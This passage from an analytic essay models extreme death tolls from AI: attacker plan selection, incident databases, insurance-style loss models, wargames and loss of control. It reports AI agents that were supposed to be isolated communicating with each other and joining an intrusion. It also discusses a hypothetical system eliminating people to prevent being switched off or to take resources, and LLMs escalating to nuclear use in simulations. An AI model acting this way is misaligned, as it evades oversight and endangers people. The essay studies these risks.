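One committee member, Gerald Brown, took the criticism further with the risk analyst Tony Cox in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), which describes an attacker who has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the toll of either to 200,000. An analyst using conventional risk assessment would predict plan B, because it is twice as likely to succeed, and recommend protecting heavily against it.

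Now suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. If it will, the attacker uses it. If not, the attacker switches to A, which still has a 30% chance. The chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72%

and some of the deaths now come from the plan that the defender ignored. The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures.

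| Defence | Attacker cannot test B | Attacker can test B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Once the attacker can test B, splitting the budget is the better choice, although the defender knows nothing new about either plan.

An attacker can also read the defender's assessment. If experts publish a ranking of five attacks by likelihood, an attacker might avoid the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The attacker would then choose the third, and the ranking would be wrong because it was published.

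Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, elite attackers succeed 50% of the time with type A attacks and 91% with type B, while ordinary attackers succeed 5% and 10% of the time. Type A still looks more dangerous in the record, where 46% of A attacks and only 11% of B attacks succeeded, because elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks and almost none of the B attacks. If the defender makes A harder, the elite attackers will switch to B and succeed more often. A casualty tail fitted to past attacks has the same weakness, because it reflects the choices attackers made against the defences of the time.

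The risk analyst Barry Ezell, who had defended the conventional approach, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples might not scale up to real assessments. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. They also quoted an evaluation of a system for predicting conflicts, in which simple models based on past values came close to the system's target of 80% accuracy but missed every new outbreak.

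Brown and Cox's examples show that the conventional method can fail because it leaves the attacker's decision out of the model, but they don't show how often it fails. They also don't rule out using probabilities. In the two-plan example, ordinary averaging would lead a defender who thought it more than 62.5% likely that the attacker could test B to split the budget.

### Choosing the deadliest of many plans

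A simple model shows how much an attacker gains by choosing. Suppose that a plan picked at random has a probability p of killing at least x people. An attacker who can compare n independent plans, and correctly identify the deadliest, will kill at least x people unless every plan falls short:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When np is small, this is approximately np. With 100 plans, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance becomes about 1 in 10,000. The chance of a more likely toll grows by a smaller factor, because no probability can exceed 100%. For example, a 1% chance rises to 63%.

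In the far tail, choosing therefore multiplies the probability of each toll by up to 100 but leaves the tail exponent unchanged. Choosing also cannot produce a toll that none of the plans could reach. If the deadliest possible plan would kill ten million people, an attacker with a million plans to choose from still cannot kill more than that.

The same formula applies to a large number of dangerous people. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines 500 people who each have a button that would destroy civilisation and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that at least one of them presses it within a decade is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. The result is alarming mainly because Torres assumes that each person has the means to destroy civilisation.

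An attacker can change the exponent only by inventing deadlier plans or overcoming whatever normally stops an attack from growing. A power law with a tail exponent of 1 behaves as if each tenfold increase in deaths were a stage that an event had a one in ten chance of passing. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts at each stage, that chance would rise to 65% and the tail exponent would fall to about 0.19. The table compares the two kinds of advantage for attacks that kill at least a million people.

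| Attacker | Chance of at least 10 million deaths | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a plan at random | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Picks the deadliest of ten plans | 65% | 9.6% | 1% |
| Makes ten attempts at each stage | 65% | 42% | 28% |

An attacker who chooses a plan only at the start needs that plan to get through all three stages, while a persistent attacker can try again after each failure. But real attackers seldom get ten independent attempts, because a failed attempt alerts people who can prevent the next one.

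### Shared weaknesses and defenders who choose

The formula for choosing among plans also assumes that they fail independently, but a terrorist group's plans usually depend on the same people, money and secrecy. Suppose 1 in 1,000 plans would reach some very large toll. With 100 independent plans, the chance of reaching it is 9.5%. But if every plan requires the group to avoid detection, and the group has only a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of reaching the toll cannot exceed 1%, however many plans it has. An AI system's plans might share a weakness too, for example if they all required its developers not to notice what it was doing.

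Defenders can also compare plans. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 plans would kill at least x people and the attacker has 100 independent plans. The deadliest has about a 1% chance of reaching x. If the defender blocks it and the attacker uses the second deadliest, the attack reaches x only if at least two of the 100 plans would. The chance of that is about 1 in 20,000, half the chance for a plan picked at random. In general, if the attacker has n plans and each reaches x with a small probability p, blocking the worst plan lowers the probability from about np to about (np)²/2, which doubles the tail exponent.

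This works only if the defender knows which plan is worst. Blocking one of the 100 at random would reduce the attacker's chance by 1%. The side that ranks the plans better therefore has the advantage, which is why Brown and Cox emphasise what the attacker might know. Human defenders would lose much of their advantage against an AI system that understood the options better than they did.

### People who wanted to kill everyone

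A few groups have tried to cause harm on the largest scale. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to start an apocalyptic war. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) reports that the cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a device to cause earthquakes. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands.

Even Aum did not want everyone to die, since it expected its own followers to survive the war. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) surveys the kinds of people who might destroy the world and argues that anyone seeking extinction must want everybody else dead and accept their own death. States and political terrorists generally want to survive, and they need living people to rule or represent. Some cults have chosen death for themselves, as when 39 members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves in 1997. Others have hoped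 for a war that would destroy their enemies. Torres found no notable group that combined the two aims.

In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), Torres distinguished four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting a global war and causing extinction. Many dangerous people have only one of these as their ultimate goal, so a count of everyone with apocalyptic ambitions would greatly overstate the number who want extinction.

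Torres also suggests that some perpetrators of school shootings would have pressed a button that killed everyone. Nobody can know this, and wanting to kill one's schoolmates is weak evidence of wanting to kill everyone. But Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would want to cause human extinction. They are somewhat reassured that this would be difficult to do alone, because most members of a group would need to share the motive, and few ideologies could persuade several people to seek extinction.

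Intent has rarely met capability partly because both are so uncommon. Suppose that one person in a million wants everyone dead, and one in a million could make it happen. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.008

If technology, including AI that helped attackers, spread the ability to one person in a thousand, the expected number would be eight. Both fractions are invented, but the calculation shows how the danger could grow quickly even if the number of people who wish for such harm stayed the same. Kallenborn and Ackerman still think terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity at present, because it would take far more expertise and resources than such groups have.

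States have been much more capable. According to Leader Maynard's *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), between 80 and 200 million people have died in mass killings since the start of the twentieth century. Mass killing is also ancient. The MIT Press Reader's *The Long History of Violent Extremism* gives an estimate of 150,000 or more deaths when Carthage fell to Rome.

Defenders of the historical approach can therefore reply that the historical record includes intentional killing. Governments and generals have compared plans for thousands of years, so war death tolls already reflect the effect of doing so. If an AI system could compare 1,000 independent plans where a general's staff had compared 100, the probability of the most extreme death tolls would rise tenfold, not a thousandfold.

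The reply is right about planning skill but less convincing about motive. Generals usually rank plans by their chance of victory, and the plan most likely to win is not necessarily the one that kills the most people. Governments that carried out mass killings wanted their own supporters to survive. The historical record therefore includes powerful agents that wanted some people to survive and weak agents that may not have wanted any survivors, but no powerful agent that wanted to kill everyone.

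### Searching for survivors

Better planning cannot make an attack deadlier than the deadliest plan available, so the larger difference between an attacker and a disaster may come after the first wave of deaths. A famine or a volcanic winter eventually ends, even if some people are still alive, but an attacker can keep looking for survivors. During the Second World War, Nazi Germany and its collaborators hunted for Jews in hiding across occupied Europe, so escaping one round-up did not make a person safe.

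Suppose that 100 isolated groups survive a catastrophe, and that an agent has a 5% chance each year of finding and killing any given group. If it stopped after a year, about 95 groups would be left. If it continued, the chance that it had killed all 100 would be about 1 in 3,000 after 50 years, 55% after 100 years and 96% after 150 years. Because few people survived the initial catastrophe, these deaths would hardly change the total toll, but they would turn the catastrophe into an extinction. Pursuit is therefore one way that probability could become concentrated at a death toll of 100% of the population.

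The example understates the agent's difficulty, because the agent would probably find the easiest groups first, and the rest could move or get better at hiding. Human pursuers would also need food, equipment and loyal successors for a century. If they wanted everyone dead, they would have to survive until they had killed everyone else, and then kill themselves.

An AI system would not need human successors, and it could survive human extinction. But to do so, it would have to keep power stations running and replace broken computers without human help, which no AI system has yet shown it can do.

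### Killing without wanting harm

An AI system might kill people without strictly being an optimising adversary. In *Agential Risks*, Torres considers a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, more likely to destroy humanity for standing in the way of its goals than out of malevolence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, materials and computing power, and people use those too. People might also switch the system off, so it would have a reason to stop them first. Kallenborn and Ackerman apply this argument to a system built only to calculate the digits of pi. Quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they note that human beings might be threats to such a system and "certainly constitute physical resources".

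This gives a system a motive to disarm people, but not necessarily to kill them all. Once nobody could interfere with it, finding a few thousand people in remote mountains might not be worth the effort. The system would have a reason to pursue them only if it expected them to become a threat again, or if it valued even a tiny increase in its own security. Competition for resources could lead to extinction without any pursuit, if the system took over so much land or changed the environment so much that nobody could survive.

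Both routes assume a system that people cannot correct and that has enough power to act on its goals. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) collects ways AI could kill all or almost all humans, and presents them as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Such scenarios help identify what would have to go wrong, but they do not show how often this would happen.

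Pursuit of survivors and competition for resources are better reasons than planning skill to doubt that the tail of historical death tolls applies to AI. Choosing among 100 plans could multiply the risk by at most 100, which would raise Grilo's 2023 estimate of extinction risk from war to only about 6 × 10^(−12) a year. A much higher estimate would need either a heavier tail to begin with or evidence that an AI system could continue its attack after human resistance had collapsed and would have a reason to.

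## AI incidents so far and loss models with borrowed distributions

Forecasters who doubt that wars, epidemics or reactors resemble AI can instead use data on the harm that AI systems have already done. Two public databases record this harm, but neither contains the death tolls needed to fit the tail of a casualty distribution.

### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database is a crowdsourced collection of incidents involving AI systems, drawn mostly from news reports. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). The MIT AI Incident Tracker builds on the same reports and adds severity ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which lists 1,498 incidents.

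Most of these incidents are nothing like a mass-casualty event. In the largest group, 567 incidents, people used AI maliciously. Another 314 involve failures or limitations of the AI systems, 243 involve discrimination or toxic content, and 196 involve misinformation.

The tracker also covers "algorithmic, or automated systems", which is broader than what most people mean by AI. One entry from 2018 lists the passengers and crew of an aeroplane as the people harmed, and rates direct physical harm 4 out of 5. If ordinary flight automation counts as AI, a single airliner crash could determine the shape of the tail, because so few other incidents have killed anyone.

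### What goes unreported

Researchers can check how much the news reports miss in California, where companies that test self-driving cars must report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the AI Incident Database never recorded more than four vehicle incidents in a month. Abraham and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two monthly series (r = 0.12). They found no significant correlation even after shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting.

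The two records can move in opposite directions. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but the database showed more incidents because of press coverage of the suspension.

Journalists are also more likely to report serious incidents, which would distort a tail fitted to news reports. Suppose that 1,000 incidents each kill at least one person and 100 of them kill at least ten, so the tail exponent is 1. If journalists report all 100 of the larger incidents but only 30% of the others, the database will contain 370 incidents. About 27% of those will have killed ten or more people, so the exponent will appear to be 0.57. A forecaster using that exponent would estimate that a toll at least a thousand times larger was about 2% as likely, when the correct figure is 0.1%.

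The number of incidents depends on how much people use AI systems, so even a complete count would not give a rate. The database contains 39 vehicle incidents from December 2020 to November 2024, when self-driving cars covered 23.4 million miles in California. Incidents per mile seem to have fallen, and Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that wider use, not greater danger, explains the number of incidents. But the fall is not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and some of the incidents happened outside California. For most other AI systems, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven.

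### Severity ratings instead of death tolls

Abraham and colleagues also examined the severity of 75 vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025. The database's analysts had rated 33 negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe. The three substantial incidents involved the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian.

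Two well-known fatal crashes, involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, are among the incidents rated negligible or minor. The ratings may still be correct, because they come from a field for national-security impact, which Abraham and colleagues suggest measures regulatory or social consequences rather than physical harm. One road death can be minor on that scale, so the ratings can't substitute for a death toll.

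The MIT tracker has more detailed ratings. It scores each incident from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, with separate scores for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Giudici and colleagues stress that these scores only rank severity. A 4 is worse than a 3, but the scale does not specify how much worse, which is needed to estimate a tail exponent.

Direct financial harm, for example, has a rating of 1 in 1,166 incidents and a rating of 5 in only ten. At most 332 incidents can therefore have a rating of 2 or more. Suppose that all 332 do. The exponent then depends on how much larger the losses are at each successive level:

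| Assumed increase in loss per level | Implied tail exponent | Relative chance of a loss 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.06 | 0.07% |
| 10 times | 0.51 | 3% |
| 100 times | 0.25 | 17% |

The same ten incidents at the top of the scale are compatible with all three rows.

Giudici and colleagues avoid this problem by using statistics that do not require distances between levels. One of their indices measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels, but Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not mean greater severity. The index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating. Environmental harm scores highest, at 0.461, because nearly all its incidents have the same low rating.

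### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, a month after the tracker's export, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody died, so the intrusion adds no data point to a casualty curve.

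The intrusion is important evidence that AI agents do not always fail independently. If each of 1,200 agents had separately had a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining an attack, we would expect one or two to join. A loss model that treats agents as independent would therefore badly underestimate the chance that hundreds fail together. We cannot tell from one intrusion how often this happens, or whether the agents would have behaved alike without communicating.

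### Extending AI incidents to eight billion deaths

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from the incident record to human extinction. He used the record as one of several reference classes, which together gave a wide range of priors for extinction by AI, and he considered it among the least informative.

He first estimated how often AI causes a "critical" incident, using records that go back to 1982. An incident counts as critical if "many humans were or were almost killed", or if it seriously disrupted, or nearly disrupted, national or global interests. Many critical incidents may therefore have killed nobody. He then fitted several curves to the death tolls of incidents classed as "severe" to estimate the chance that such an incident would kill eight billion people. He multiplied the two estimates and divided by 0.1333, apparently to convert between the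 two classes of incident, then averaged the answers.

The results for a 50-year period ranged from 0 to 0.104%, with a weighted average of 0.072%. Freitas-Groff called the fit "tenuous and poor". He found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems killed people, and thought the most reasonable count was fewer than ten. Vasco Grilo's estimates of extinction by war varied enormously with the choice of curve, and he had about 20 years of large death tolls to work with.

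Freitas-Groff's summary figures also contain an error. His geometric mean for 50 years, 0.139%, is higher than the maximum, which is impossible for an average. The 50-year averages are five times the ten-year ones, but the maximum is the same for both periods. He seems to have forgotten to scale it up, in which case the 50-year maximum should be about 0.5%.

He noticed another inconsistency himself. When he calculated the risk per AI company or per patent instead of per year, the chance of eight billion deaths was much lower, even for all companies or patents since 1982 combined. He called this "basically a fluke of distributional fit".

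Even if the extrapolation were valid, he would expect it to underestimate the risk from future systems, which will probably be more powerful than those in the database. The calculation is therefore not evidence that the risk is below 0.1%, or that it is above zero.

### Borrowing a distribution

Risk modellers who lack data on a new machine can start with data on the one it replaces. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls the result a "lookalike distribution". He suggests keeping the old distribution for most outcomes and adding a small chance of something much worse:

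F_AI(x) = (1 − ε) F_old(x) + ε F_Z(x)

Each F is the probability that the loss is no larger than x. F_old comes from the older process, F_Z is a heavy-tailed distribution such as the generalised Pareto, and ε is the chance that a loss comes from F_Z. Experts choose ε and the shape of the tail, then revise them as data arrive.

Perrier tried this on an imaginary delivery company that uses AI to forecast demand, pick goods in a warehouse and deliver them. A warehouse robot takes 8 units of time on average, compared with 10 for the older process, but has a 2% chance of a failure that could cause a very long delay. In one simulation, using AI throughout cut the average total from 13.0 to 11.8 but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. The losses are measured in time or cost, not deaths.

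Perrier put the heavier tail into the model himself, so this result does not show that AI makes rare failures worse. In a second simulation, with different links between the three stages, the ordinary average rose as well. The part he added can also fail to produce unusually large errors. His AI forecaster has a small chance of making an "extreme" error, but with the numbers he chose, that error averages only about 4, while the forecaster's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10.

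For deaths, the assumed exponent matters far more than anything else in the formula. Suppose that AI causes 50 fatal incidents a year, and that 2% of them come from a power law starting at ten deaths. That is one such incident a year on average. If the older process never causes a mass-casualty event, the yearly rate of incidents that kill at least x people is

50 × 0.02 × (x / 10)^(−a)

where a is the tail exponent. The table shows what this implies for different exponents. Its last column caps each death toll at the world population.

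| Tail exponent | Incidents with at least 100 deaths in five years | Average wait for 800 million deaths | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 9,000 years | 570,000 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 850,000 years | 6,700 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 80 million years | 220 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 700 billion years | 30 |

Five years of data would hardly distinguish these rows. If no incident killed 100 people in that time, the evidence would favour an exponent of 1 over 0.5 by only three to one, although the waits they imply differ by a factor of 9,000. Borrowing an exponent from wars, earthquakes or accidents would also leave the wait uncertain, because their exponents range from about 0.5 to 0.8, which imply waits of between 9,000 and 2 million years.

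Perrier's other method starts with the old distribution unchanged and refits it as AI data arrive. This works well for common outcomes, which soon supply enough data, but extreme outcomes are rare, so errors in the tail will take the longest to correct.

### Asking underwriters about imagined disasters

Another way to fill the gap is to invent disasters and ask insurers to estimate their losses. The US government already does this for terrorism. In one exercise, it described a bombing that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. Insurers can estimate their losses without a record of similar attacks because they know which buildings and workers they cover in the affected area.

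*Dark Speculation* proposes a similar routine for AI. An agency writes a detailed scenario, underwriters estimate its probability and cost, and the agency publishes the results and starts again with a new scenario. The aim is to include disasters that people can imagine but have not yet seen. Underwriters are a reasonable group to ask, since insurers' premiums once forecast reactor accidents better than the engineers' calculations did.

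The estimates go into a compound Poisson model. Disasters arrive at random at an average rate λ, each causes a loss Z, and the total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters so far. The expected loss per year is λ multiplied by the average of Z. If underwriters expect a type of disaster once in 200 years, with an average of 10,000 deaths, it contributes 50 deaths a year.

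According to *Dark Speculation*, an analyst who relies only on observed events will underestimate the risk. If all the imagined disasters together would cause 100 deaths a year and the analyst notices 30% of them, the estimate will be 70 deaths too low. This follows from the formula, but it assumes that the underwriters' figures are correct on average. The model allows for random errors in their loss estimates, which cancel out over many scenarios, but more scenarios will not correct a mistaken view of AI that all the underwriters share. *Dark Speculation* does consider that frightened experts may exaggerate a disaster's probability or losses.

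The probabilities are harder to estimate than the losses. The Atlanta exercise specified a street corner and a time of day, and the chance of exactly that attack was practically zero. To get a useful rate, someone has to decide how many similar attacks the scenario represents, without counting any of them twice. The exercise avoided this problem because it mainly asked insurers for losses, but a forecast of AI risk has to estimate probabilities too.

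The model also assumes a finite average loss, but the average is infinite when the tail exponent is 1 or less, unless something caps the losses. Insurers can cap their own losses by limiting what they pay. In the example with one heavy-tailed incident a year, suppose a policy covers at most 1,000 deaths per incident. If the tail exponent fell from 1 to 0.5, which means a thicker tail, the average number of deaths covered each year would rise from about 56 to 190. An insurer could respond by roughly tripling its premium. With a cap of eight billion deaths, the same change would multiply the average by about 2,600.

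An insurer can do business without knowing much about the far tail, because someone else bears the losses above the policy's limit. For the same reason, the price of a policy with a low limit contains almost no information about the chance of a global catastrophe.

### What a real fit would need

To fit the tail of a casualty distribution for AI, researchers would need an actual death toll for each incident and a complete list of incidents above some threshold, such as ten deaths. They would also need to know how widely people used each system, what part it played in the deaths, and which incidents had a common cause. California's rules for self-driving cars show that a government can collect some of this information. Abraham and colleagues recommend similar rules for other kinds of AI, with reporting deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest,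 and legal protection for companies that disclose near-misses.

Even with good reporting, researchers couldn't estimate the tail exponent precisely until many deadly incidents had occurred. The standard error of the estimate is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. With 100 incidents and an estimate of 0.5, the 95% range would run from about 0.4 to 0.6. In the example above, the average wait for 800 million deaths would then be between 1,400 and 55,000 years. At one incident a year, collecting those 100 incidents would take a century. If the true exponent were 0.5, the deadliest of them would more likely than not have killed over 200,000 people.

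By then the early incidents would describe obsolete systems, and combining them with later ones would assume that a century of changes in AI had not changed the tail of the death-toll distribution. Near-misses provide evidence sooner and with fewer deaths, which is why nuclear researchers study them. But to estimate a death toll from a near-miss, researchers must judge what would have happened if one more safeguard had failed.

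## Which AI harms could follow the historical pattern

Vasco Grilo used past war deaths to argue that war is extremely unlikely to cause extinction. A commenter parodied this by arguing that machines have killed only a tiny fraction of the world population in traffic and factory accidents, so AI, as another type of machine, is extremely unlikely to wipe out humanity. The commenter thought the parody's mistake was putting advanced AI in the same category as cars and construction machinery, and added that people who worry about extinction from war may likewise have in mind a kind of war that doesn't belong in the same category as past wars.

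The parody has plenty of data, since road crashes alone kill more than a million people a year. It fails because a crash ends when the vehicles stop moving, and that would not stop an AI system that could copy itself or direct people. This suggests that historical death tolls can show how likely a harm is to kill very large numbers of people only to the extent that the harm starts, spreads and stops for the same reasons as the past events.

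Grilo agreed about car crashes, but replied that past wars are a much better guide to future wars than car crashes are to advanced AI. He still considers past wars and terrorist attacks strong evidence that an AI war or terrorist attack would not cause extinction. But for the risk that AI displaces humanity, he would look instead at how other species have died out.

The test can also show that the historical pattern holds only in part. Roughly, what starts an event determines the rate, how deadly it is as it spreads determines the scale, and what stops it determines the shape of the tail. If AI made wars more common but changed nothing else, a forecaster could keep the curve for war deaths and raise only the rate.

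*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by who or what is responsible: people who misuse AI, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, or the way AI interacts with society as a whole. These categories help in choosing safeguards but not in choosing which historical record to compare a risk with, because a virus spreads the same way whether a terrorist or an AI system released it.

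### War

A war fought with AI would still need weapons and supplies, and its death toll would still depend on how many people the weapons and any resulting famine could reach. Estimates of that toll should therefore start with the record of past wars and models of nuclear war. AI could change how often wars begin and how likely a small war is to grow.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race to develop AI could leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and tempt some nuclear powers to let machines make launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI made it easier to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike, every nuclear power would have to worry about losing its own.

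AI could also make war less likely, since its decisions might be more rational than those of frightened leaders. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines smaller wars in which great powers back one side. An autonomous weapon might hit the wrong target and draw a great power in, but AI might also improve early warning. The paper calls it "somewhat likely" that AI will make great-power war more probable, but does not resolve the counterarguments.

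Several researchers have looked for evidence by having language models play the leaders of states. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Schneider (2024) and five co-authors tested five models. All five escalated conflicts to some degree, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reported more alarming results from newer models, though it had not been peer reviewed when it appeared. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* says at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation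 shows* puts the figure at about 75%, perhaps because it counts players rather than games. No model ever made a concession, even when losing.

Full nuclear war was rare, however. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents built into the simulation. This rarity matters more than the 95% figure for estimating the largest death tolls, because most of the possible deaths would come from full nuclear war.

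The rules of the game may explain much of the escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and let their players write any move, whereas Payne's players chose from a menu.

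*The Prompt War* (2025) tested what makes models favour military intervention by giving each model 640 invented situations, 100 times each. Public support at home and a good chance of victory had the largest effects, about twice those of expected deaths, economic damage and international condemnation. If these factors influence human leaders to a similar degree, AI advice would change the causes of war little, but the experiment did not compare the models with people.

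Even a modest effect on escalation could considerably change the chance of the largest death tolls. With a tail exponent of 0.5, which is typical for wars, a war that has killed 10,000 people has a 32% chance of reaching 100,000 and a 1% chance of reaching 100 million. If AI raised the chance of each tenfold increase to 40%, the chance of reaching 100 million would be 2.6%. Wargames cannot establish how much AI would actually change these chances. Matlin (2026) points out in *Position* that a language model in an open-ended wargame may determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. He considers such games useful for exposing failures, but not for showing that a system is safe. Payne himself doubts that any state will soon give AI direct control of nuclear weapons.

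### Biological attacks

AI could raise the rate of biological attacks by helping more people make a dangerous pathogen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no human instruction. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off.

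Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.76). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (p = 0.06). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The low success rates make the main result hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they combined the data from all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI could have been anything from a moderate handicap to a substantial advantage.

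The trial is even less informative about the models of 2026, because models have improved since and people have had more practice using them. It also tested beginners, who often could not tell when an answer was wrong, so it is weak evidence about what AI can do for trained scientists. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as an attacker would. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of newer models.

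Suppose the trial's figures did apply to attackers. The combined analysis of the three central tasks gives an upper limit for the success rate with AI of 2.35 times the rate without it. If the number of attacks rose in proportion, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of extinction risk from bioterrorism would rise from 1.4 × 10^(−6) to 3.3 × 10^(−6) a year. That increase is small compared with the twentyfold reduction from assuming one lethal attack every 20 years instead of one a year.

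AI would have a much larger effect if it helped a skilled team design a pathogen that escaped the usual limits on disease, such as immunity. The death tolls of natural epidemics are a reasonable guide to what happens after someone releases a natural pathogen, but both they and the few recorded biological attacks are a poor guide to an engineered pathogen that escapes those limits. The recorded attacks are mainly useful for estimating how often people attempt one.

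### Faults in medicine and infrastructure

An accident caused by an AI fault at one chemical plant or dam resembles any other industrial accident, because the same physical limits apply. But accident catalogues might miss deaths caused by faulty medical software. If a faulty dosing system killed one in every 10,000 patients and 100 million people were treated on its advice, it would kill 10,000 people, but a hospital with 5,000 of those patients would probably see at most one death.

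A faulty AI dosing system is more like a drug with undiscovered side effects than an explosion. Both do damage through wide adoption until somebody notices a pattern and withdraws the product. AI could change how many people a fault affects before then, so a forecaster would need to know how quickly hospitals adopt a system and how well they track the results.

A fault in one infrastructure service can spread to others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how communications depend on electricity, deliveries depend on communications, and food and health care depend on deliveries. A small fault in an essential service can therefore do more damage than a large one in an isolated system. But Sienicki and Sienicki add that a failure won't necessarily spread between connected services, because backups and emergency crews may contain it. AI changes the likelihood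 of extreme death tolls here mainly if the backups rely on the same AI model as the systems they are supposed to replace.

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks already spread through shared software and usually stop when people repair or disconnect it. Much of this would still be true with AI, so insurance claims are a sensible starting point for estimating how many organisations an attack might affect. AI could help attackers find weaknesses or help defenders fix them, so it could make attacks more or less frequent. If AI doubled the frequency of large cyber events without changing their sizes, the estimated wait for one 100 times as large as any in 2020–2024 would fall from 206 years to 103.

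The record of cyberattack claims can't be used to estimate deaths. The largest death tolls would probably come from events that a cyberattack triggered. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions new threats to the command and control of nuclear weapons. If such an attack started a nuclear war, the number of deaths would depend on warheads and food supplies, not on how many computers the attacker had reached. A forecaster would need the cyber record to estimate how often attacks happen, and models of nuclear war to estimate how many people would die.

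### Loss of control

People have never lost control of an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity, so they disagree about which historical record is most comparable. Grilo uses the extinction of other species, relying on an analysis by Steinhardt. Most species died out because of a newly arrived species they had no chance to adapt to, a natural disaster, or habitat destruction caused by either. The new species also had to be able to reproduce without the species it was destroying, or the two would have declined together.

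Advanced AI resembles a newly arrived competing species in some ways, but today's AI systems still depend on people. Even if that changed, people would differ from earlier species, which did not design their competitors and could not test or alter them first. The record of extinctions is therefore more useful for identifying dangerous conditions than for estimating a base rate.

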